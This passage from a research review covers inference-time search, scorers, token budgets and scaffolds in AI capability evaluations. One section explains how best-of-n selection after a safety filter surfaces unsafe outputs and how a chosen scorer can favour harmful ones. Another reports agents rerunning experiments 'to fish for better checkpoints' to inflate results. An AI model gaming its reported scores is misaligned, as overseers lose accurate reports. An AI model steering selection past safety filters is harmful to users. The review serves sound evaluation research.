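The ceiling is much lower for harder tasks. With the same scorer and p = 1 in 1,000, only about 5% of accepted answers are correct. Raising this to 90% would require a scorer that accepts at most about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, which would fall from 72% to 57% if the scorer in the first example rejected half of them. Iyengar found an extreme case on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Requiring a model-based checker's approval cut the share of problems an agent solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct solutions and the agent had only one attempt.

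Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling with experiments on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the scorer and much more extensive tests to determine which programs were correct. The less capable the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. A scorer that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, does not impose this ceiling.

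Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. In the example above, a penalty of 4 makes the average value of an accepted answer 0.72 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.4, so a user facing that penalty would do better not to search at all.

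They found that the share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. The formula does not depend on the number of attempts, but it describes a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. The search finishes the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs it accepts later come mostly from tasks with a low p. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked the accepted answers and found that they were wrong more often when the prompt had needed more attempts before the scorer accepted anything. Language-model judges underestimated how often this happened.

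Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released for 17 models, and measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original unit tests. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. With these values of f, if the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would be correct, against 88% of the weak model's. An evaluator has to measure f again for each new model, because a value from an older one is likely to be too low.

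### Adding more scorers

Pooling several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if scorers' errors are independent and average to zero, choosing outputs by the scorers' mean rating approaches choosing by true quality as the pool grows. If the scorers share a bias, their pooled ranking converges on the biased one.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse an idealised case with two possible answers and normally distributed scores. If each scorer alone is right 84% of the time, then by their formula ten combined scorers with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten scorers are right 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 92%.

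Real judges make many of the same errors. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the share of wrong answers accepted and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts.

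A scorer that works well in one subject can work poorly in another. A rating that combined many scorers picked correct answers on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it picked correct answers on only about 43% of problems, fewer than a single judge did.

### Safety filters followed by rankings

Many systems first discard outputs that a safety filter flags, then return the highest-rated of the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term "safety hacking" for cases where this procedure selects an unsafe output that the filter missed. If such outputs tend to have the highest ratings, drawing more samples makes safety hacking more likely.

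They prove that the filter's average accuracy cannot rule this out. In their simplest case, a share ε of outputs are unsafe but pass the filter, and the scorer ranks them above everything else. Best-of-n then returns an unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which equals the upper limit derived earlier. With ε = 1%, this probability is 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier checked whether the top-ranked response was harmful. When at least one response passed the filter, the share of selected responses that the classifier labeled harmful rose from 9.1% with one response per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model but the same responses, filter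 and classifier, the share fell to 6.8%.

Wachi and colleagues separated two causes of these failures. At 256 samples, in 1.6% of cases no safe response passed the filter, with either reward model. An unsafe response outranked every safe one in 11.7% of cases with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second. The rise in failures therefore came from the ranking, and a better ranking reversed it.

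A softened rule limits how far selection can favour any one output, which reduces both the damage from a bad scorer and the benefit of a good one. With the first reward model, it kept the harmful share closer to its starting level. With the second, it selected harmful responses 8.7% of the time, more than ordinary best-of-n did.

### Testing the scorer along with the model

These results mean that the scorer is part of the system being tested. An evaluator who approves a frozen model after testing single outputs has not tested best-of-256 with that model, and a best-of-256 test covers only the reward model it used.

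A capability score obtained with a weak scorer will become outdated as scorers improve, even if the model doesn't change. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that improving only the scorer, through finer-grained scores, repeated ratings and separate criteria, led to better best-of-n results on long agent tasks. In the worked example with p = 0.05, reducing f from 2% to 0.2% raises the ceiling from 72% to 96%. Evaluators can allow for such improvements by also reporting coverage, which no scorer can exceed when choosing among the same attempts.

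The tests that select an output should not also be used to grade it. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the original unit tests for both, because every accepted program would have counted as correct. The same problem arises when a safety filter is used both to select outputs and to judge whether they are safe.

The safety risk from search also depends on who chooses the scorer. A company may choose one that ranks harmful outputs low, and search may then make its product safer than single draws would. Someone seeking harmful outputs can choose a scorer that ranks them high. If that scorer recognises them reliably, best-of-n returns a harmful output whenever the batch contains one, so the probability of getting one is the full 1 − (1 − p)^n.

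## Experiments that raise the compute budget

Evaluators can use extra computation to choose among finished outputs. They can also use it to let a single run continue longer, so that the model can test an idea, find a mistake and start again. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published an experiment on how much this raises measured capability. It covered twelve models, seven benchmarks and budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

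The main experiment used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models worked on TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software engineering problems), FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions from many subjects) and the hard subset of HealthBench (100 medical conversations). Each model made ten runs at each task, nearly 24,000 in all. In five of the ten, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, it always received the message "Your answer has been saved".

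The results for the remaining two benchmarks, which test hacking, came from earlier AISI work with an overlapping set of models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a security weakness to find a hidden string. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Models always received feedback on success in these runs.

The scaffold in the main experiment was simple. The model reasons, uses a tool if the task allows any, reads the result and continues. Three features let a run go on for a long time:

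- A high token cap. It was 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million for TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million for the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones.
- Summaries of earlier turns. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. Otherwise the run would have had to stop once it filled the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once.
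- Repeated submission. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one a message invited it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The run stopped early if a judge model found three submissions in a row equivalent.

McFadyen and colleagues left out more elaborate methods on purpose, so their results are a lower bound on what search can get from these models.

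### The capability curve

A capability curve plots success against the computation allowed. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from complete runs. For run i, let s_i be the credit it finally earns: 1 if any of its submissions is correct and 0 if none is, or the highest score among the submissions on HealthBench. Let κ_i be the number of tokens used when the run first earns that credit. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

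S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs, which is the share of runs that have succeeded within t tokens. If three of four runs succeed, after 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does, the curve is at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget.

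Such a curve cannot fall, because a run still counts as solved if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one. It measures whether any submission in the run was correct, so a user without an answer key may get worse results. Counting only the first or last submission did not lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot on some other benchmarks, using a language model to pick one of the submissions recovered much of the loss from counting only the first or last.

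To test whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in per cent, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They say a curve has reached a plateau if g is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the second half of the budget then adds less than 0.3 points.

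This standard is hard to meet with so few tasks. FrontierMath has 12 problems, each run five times per feedback condition, so a model's curve contains 60 runs. A single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5, far above the threshold. On TerminalBench, with 430 runs, two late successes are enough to exceed it. The test can detect that a curve is still rising, but a model that fails it may have very little left to gain.

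By this test, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the 16,000 tokens that published evaluations typically allow. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The exceptions were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

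### Gains beyond published budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the score at their cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets vary, they used the largest. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the experiment | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
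|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's curve was climbing almost as fast as FrontierMath's. It seems to have little left to gain only because its cap was just 37% above the largest published budget. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times as large added only a third of a point.

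The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the paper reports an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points, so some models gained little and others a great deal. With only 12 problems, 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per model, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. The result is better evidence that a budget of 1 million tokens is too small for FrontierMath than it is of the size of the shortfall.

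AISI's own summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports larger gains than the table, mainly because the paper starts counting from a higher budget. In the summary, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while the paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. TerminalBench's published rules limit time instead of tokens, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens and counted gains only from the upper figure. For SWE-Bench Pro, they converted published limits of 50 to 250 turns to between 0.5 million and 16 million tokens, and again counted gains only from the upper figure. Most of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million tokens lies below those starting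 points, so an evaluator who used one of the stricter published limits would miss far more improvement than the table suggests.

The two sources probably also use different units. The blog post reports an improvement of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens. This is probably a relative increase from the score at 1 million tokens, because the average score rises by only 11.9 percentage points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. The average score at 5 million tokens was 41.7%, so a 22% relative increase implies a score of about 34% at 1 million. Read the same way, the 25% improvement on TerminalBench is a rise from about 53% to 66%.

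### What feedback adds

Allowing more than one submission raised the success rate on every benchmark in the main experiment. The gain from the first submission to the best level reached was 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Three or four submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

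Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models that were told whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points from further submissions, compared with 9.3 for models that were not. The evaluator's answer key served as a perfect scorer, and the models had no tools to check their own answers. Someone with a real expert question and no answer key should expect at most the smaller gain.

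The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points against 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. Feedback is a realistic assumption in programming and hacking, because a programmer often has tests to run and a hacker can see whether a password works.

The results only partly support AISI's suggestion that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work. A larger budget raised FrontierMath scores almost as much without feedback (11.4 points) as with it (11.9), perhaps because a model can test a mathematical conjecture by running code. But in HealthBench runs with feedback, the model received an exact count of points after every answer, and the larger budget still raised scores by only half a point.

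How the runs ended affects how the flat curves should be interpreted. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped with budget left because the model began repeating itself. With feedback, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs used up their 30 million tokens. A higher cap could hardly have helped those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches or a less strict rule for stopping repetition might have. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro therefore reflects this scaffold as much as the models.

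### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can use a fixed number of tokens for one long run (serial search) or several shorter ones (parallel search). McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token cap with ten independent runs at a tenth of the cap each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten short runs pull ahead |
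|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Short independent attempts work well for questions that a model can answer in a single response. An attempt at a software task needs a minimum amount of reading, editing and testing to succeed, so splitting the budget across attempts helps only if each one gets enough compute to complete the whole task.

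The right-hand scores are pass@10 scores, so achieving them in practice requires somebody to recognise the successful run. The HealthBench score is probably also too high. An answer passed if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it at least 0.38 out of 1. When McFadyen and colleagues compared this judge with two stronger ones, its scores scattered around theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24. They argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that is true of an average, not of the best of ten, where one overestimate is enough to pass. An answer that deserves 0.25 would pass 29% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time if the errors were independent. The real effect is smaller because the judge's errors tended to fall on the same questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the 19-point gain there is sound.

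Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model had the smaller gain in 13 pairs on TerminalBench and in 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the pattern was weakest. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

Yet the newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets on most benchmarks, and AISI concludes that they make better use of extra compute. Both findings are possible because parallel and serial search help with different failures. Restarting helps when a model goes wrong on a task it could have solved in a short run. McFadyen and colleagues found that this happens less often with newer models, which solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six benchmarks in this analysis. A longer run helps when the task needs many steps,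 and newer models could solve more of those tasks. For example, a newer model may solve a problem that takes at least 2 million tokens in one run of 10 million, but never in ten runs of 1 million. Splitting the budget would then lower its score, but not the score of an older model that fails either way.

The comparison holds the total budget fixed, but a determined user can spend more. Ten full-length runs cost up to ten times as much as one, but they include everything that a single run would have found. The smaller gain from splitting the budget gives evaluators of new models a reason to prefer long runs when money is short, but it is not evidence that repeating long runs no longer helps.

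### Budgets and time horizons in hacking tests

AISI first raised its budgets for hacking tasks, where larger budgets have had the most consistent effect. In March 2026 it published tests, run with the AI security company Irregular, of models released up to November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular limited models to 1,000 turns instead of capping tokens, and also saw success rates continue to rise. Both groups found that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times as large as typical ones, while older models' success rates levelled off at smaller budgets.

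In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, each further point requires a budget about 14% larger, or about 0.3 million extra tokens at 2 million and 7 million extra at 50 million.

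A run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, and Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. An attacker with one target pays for only one task, but an evaluator pays for many tasks, models and repeats. At $10 a run, running ten models five times each on 71 tasks costs about $35,500.

Irregular proposes using cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to judge how large a budget is worth having. Cost per success is high for small budgets, because very short runs almost never succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. Successes are cheapest at that budget, but it can be well below the budget needed to show what a model can do. If runs in AISI's illustration cost $0.40 with the small budget and $10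 with the large one, each success costs $8 with the small budget and $33 with the large one. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network may be quite willing to pay $33.

Larger budgets also raise estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI uses a probability of 80% and normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Its estimate for hacking tasks at the frontier rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

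The budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated at the smaller budget that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months.

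A fixed budget holds back newer models more because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons. The minimum token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, so any cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

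AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. These figures rise faster than AISI's own exponent implies. Even with an exponent of 1, a one-hour task would take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour week only 40 times as many as an hour. The rule is therefore a poor basis for setting budgets.

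The 14-hour horizon also deserves caution because it lies beyond the data. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier explained that it kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a fitting method that keeps the horizon finite in such cases. The data show that the horizon is several times as long at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million, but they are not enough to determine whether the longer horizon is 10 hours or 30.

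METR's results suggest that such growth at high budgets does not extend to every kind of software task, as AISI acknowledges.

### Very long runs: rebuilding programs and inventing methods

Other evaluators have used far larger budgets than AISI. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, a model must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, with more for the largest programs, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. By comparison, many software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task.

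Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, one short of the full score the benchmark requires. An evaluation that stopped at $10 could not have produced this result.

Much of the success probably depends on the feedback available. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program on any input and compare the output with that of its own version. It can also score its code against hundreds of visible tests, so it always knows how much of the job remains. The evaluators hold back about a third of the tests to catch programs that merely hard-code the answers. The models may also have seen the original source code in training, since the programs are public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that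 models rebuilt some programs they had not memorised and failed on some they had, but it cannot rule out some help from memory.

Even with large budgets, models could not solve every task. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch in June 2026 with 56% of tasks solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed on the most complex programs. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Model quality therefore still mattered a great deal even when money was hardly a constraint.

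Models have since used budgets of this size on at least one other benchmark. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which asks models to translate working programs into another language, the leading model in late October used about 352 million tokens per test, at a cost of about $76.

Epoch AI got a very different result when the task was to invent something. The target in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) was a recent method for training language models, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The study used two models that had never seen the paper describing that method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each agent received a strong existing method as a baseline, no internet access, and 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, to develop a new method that would beat the baseline.

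Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human researchers' result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at equal running time and removed gains from changes outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents used part of the compute budget to make their results look better. They reran nearly identical training experiments and kept the best scores, although their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). This is best-of-n with a noisy scorer, so the best score tends to rise with more reruns even though the method being measured stays the same. An automatic evaluation based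 on the agents' reported scores would have shown capability rising with compute.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the paper but still fell short of its score. Astra did best, partially reconstructing the human method. Fable 5.1 started to reconstruct it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

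Two other experiments had similar results. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes a study in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. After the original authors reviewed what the agents wrote, the newsletter concluded that agents cannot yet do open-ended research of this kind. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work for days on training a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task with a clear numerical score. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 closed far more of the gap to the human record than other models did, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

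The three experiments cover few tasks, and Owen and Bye tested only one research problem. None of them measured success over a wide range of budgets, so none shows that a larger budget would have failed. Still, $251 of search completed a programming job that might take a person weeks, while spending thousands of dollars produced almost no invention. One likely reason is that the programming job allowed a quick, exact test after every change. Training experiments are slow and their results vary by chance, so an agent learns much less from each attempt.

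### The exchange rate between training and inference

If a frozen model improves with more inference compute, the gain can be expressed as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this from published benchmark results. It groups models by training compute and finds how many tokens each group's best models need to reach the same score. The post concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the larger training run. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated 10 to 100 times as much.

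The figure of 1.4 does not follow from the underlying numbers. On GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with 10²⁵ operations reached with 111,300. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is still within the earlier range. The ratio also compares tokens rather than computation. A model trained with less computation is usually smaller and uses less computation per token, so the exchange rate in computation is probably more favourable to search than either figure.

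If the range from 1.16 to 1.4 applied to AISI's tests, the twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to about 8 to 13 times as much training. This is only a rough estimate, because the range comes from multiple-choice science questions and AISI's budgets apply to long hacking tasks.

The gain from each additional token differs widely between tasks, even for closely related models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. On hard tasks, search may therefore help a strong model a great deal but a weakly trained one only a little.

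In the same data, scores level off at some number of tokens in every half-year period, although that number has generally grown. This does not conflict with AISI's finding that hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Most of these benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers without a long series of actions, and the curves join the results of different models, each at its published settings. AISI raised the budget of the same frozen model, which more directly tests what a user could gain after release.

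## Experiments that change the scaffold and measure capability

A user can also keep the token budget the same and replace the scaffold, which is the program around the model. Some experiments found no detectable difference between scaffolds, while others found gaps of nearly 30 percentage points. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how good the weaker scaffold was.

### The main designs

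The simplest common scaffold is a loop called ReAct. The model takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it submits an answer.

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without access to tools. The scaffold then gives the plan to a fresh copy of the model, which carries it out with tools.

Other scaffolds give copies of the model different roles. In METR's Triframe, each step of a run goes as follows:

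1. An adviser suggests a strategy.
2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

Triframe therefore selects at every step, which can change the outcome of a run far more than selecting among finished runs. The Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) has similar roles but selects less often. A planner breaks up the task, an actor works on it with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or triggers another round.

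Commercial coding agents are closer to the simple loop. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as a single loop with a more sophisticated file editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code as a loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, such as instructions to keep to-do lists, and each developer has optimised its agent for its own models.

### Training against scaffolding in 2024

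In March 2024, METR published an early estimate of how much capability better scaffolding could add to a finished model. It tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. METR allowed each run up to 500,000 tokens, enough for success rates to level off.

With a basic scaffold, the model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30% afterwards. (METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded figures.) That training changed the weights, so it doesn't count as search.

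METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fixed and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's tool-calling format, then added tools for file editing, browsing and structured reasoning. Finally, it had GPT-4 propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

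METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work, but the evidence was weak. The two success rates each had a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been anything from about zero to 16 points. METR had tried only a limited set of techniques and expected "substantial headroom to remain". However, it had chosen tasks partly because they were within reach of agents like these, which tends to exaggerate differences between the agents.

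METR also ran two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. An evaluator who started from either one would have measured a larger gain from the same improvements.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Much more engineering work has gone into Claude Code and Codex than into METR's scaffolds, so METR's published time horizons might be too low. METR checked this in February 2026 by remeasuring Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code instead of ReAct, and GPT-5 with Codex instead of Triframe.

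To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used bootstrap samples, which are data sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the real results. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of samples. Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens is an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Success with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the estimated horizon barely changed.

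Each commercial product was compared with the better of METR's own two scaffolds for that model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

METR's reading of the runs suggests that both products lost performance because they ran without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to accept it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, with no user present who might have rejected it.

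The test does not rule out sizeable gains from scaffolding. METR thinks small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at its tasks. It also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a related model that might use Codex much better. METR doubts that using this model would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter to a safety case.

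### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In June 2026, Jason Starace, an independent researcher, found much larger differences on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He preregistered his predictions and ran five models under three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

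The table gives accuracy on Level 2. A software defect caused most of the technical errors. The figures in brackets exclude the runs it interrupted, and the other figures count them as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) | 20 (26) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) | 10 (22) |
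| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) | 14 (28) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

The gap for Opus 4.7 is 28 or 14 points, depending on how a software defect is handled. Anthropic's servers had begun to return an error code that its own software library could not read. This affected 314 runs, all with Claude models and none with ReAct. It interrupted 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater.

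Counting all 43 runs as wrong gives the gap of 14 points, which is too low if any of them would have succeeded. Excluding them gives 28 points, but this assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is probably too generous, because the error tended to occur in long runs, after the software had removed earlier web pages from the running text to save space, and long runs are likely to involve harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

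Starace also reports a gap of 14 points on the questions for which every combination of model and scaffold had at least one clean run. This gap is not evidence for the lower figure, because the analysis still counts interrupted runs as wrong. It includes all 5,940 runs on those questions (132 questions × 15 combinations × 3 attempts).

#### Different tools and no reasoning

Starace also used an unmodified public version of ReAct with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the scaffold's design and its tools.

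Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of design. For Opus 4.7, the difference is 4 points, or 1 with the interrupted runs excluded, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Much of the 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools. But Planner-Actor-Rater was 20 to 26 points better for Haiku 4.5 and 11 points worse for Gemini, so design alone can have a large effect, and the best design for one model can be a poor one for another.

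The models also ran with reasoning switched off. Starace had planned to leave it on, but pilot runs showed the cost would be unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help most when the model does not otherwise reason before acting, so the gaps could be smaller at the settings people normally use for hard questions.

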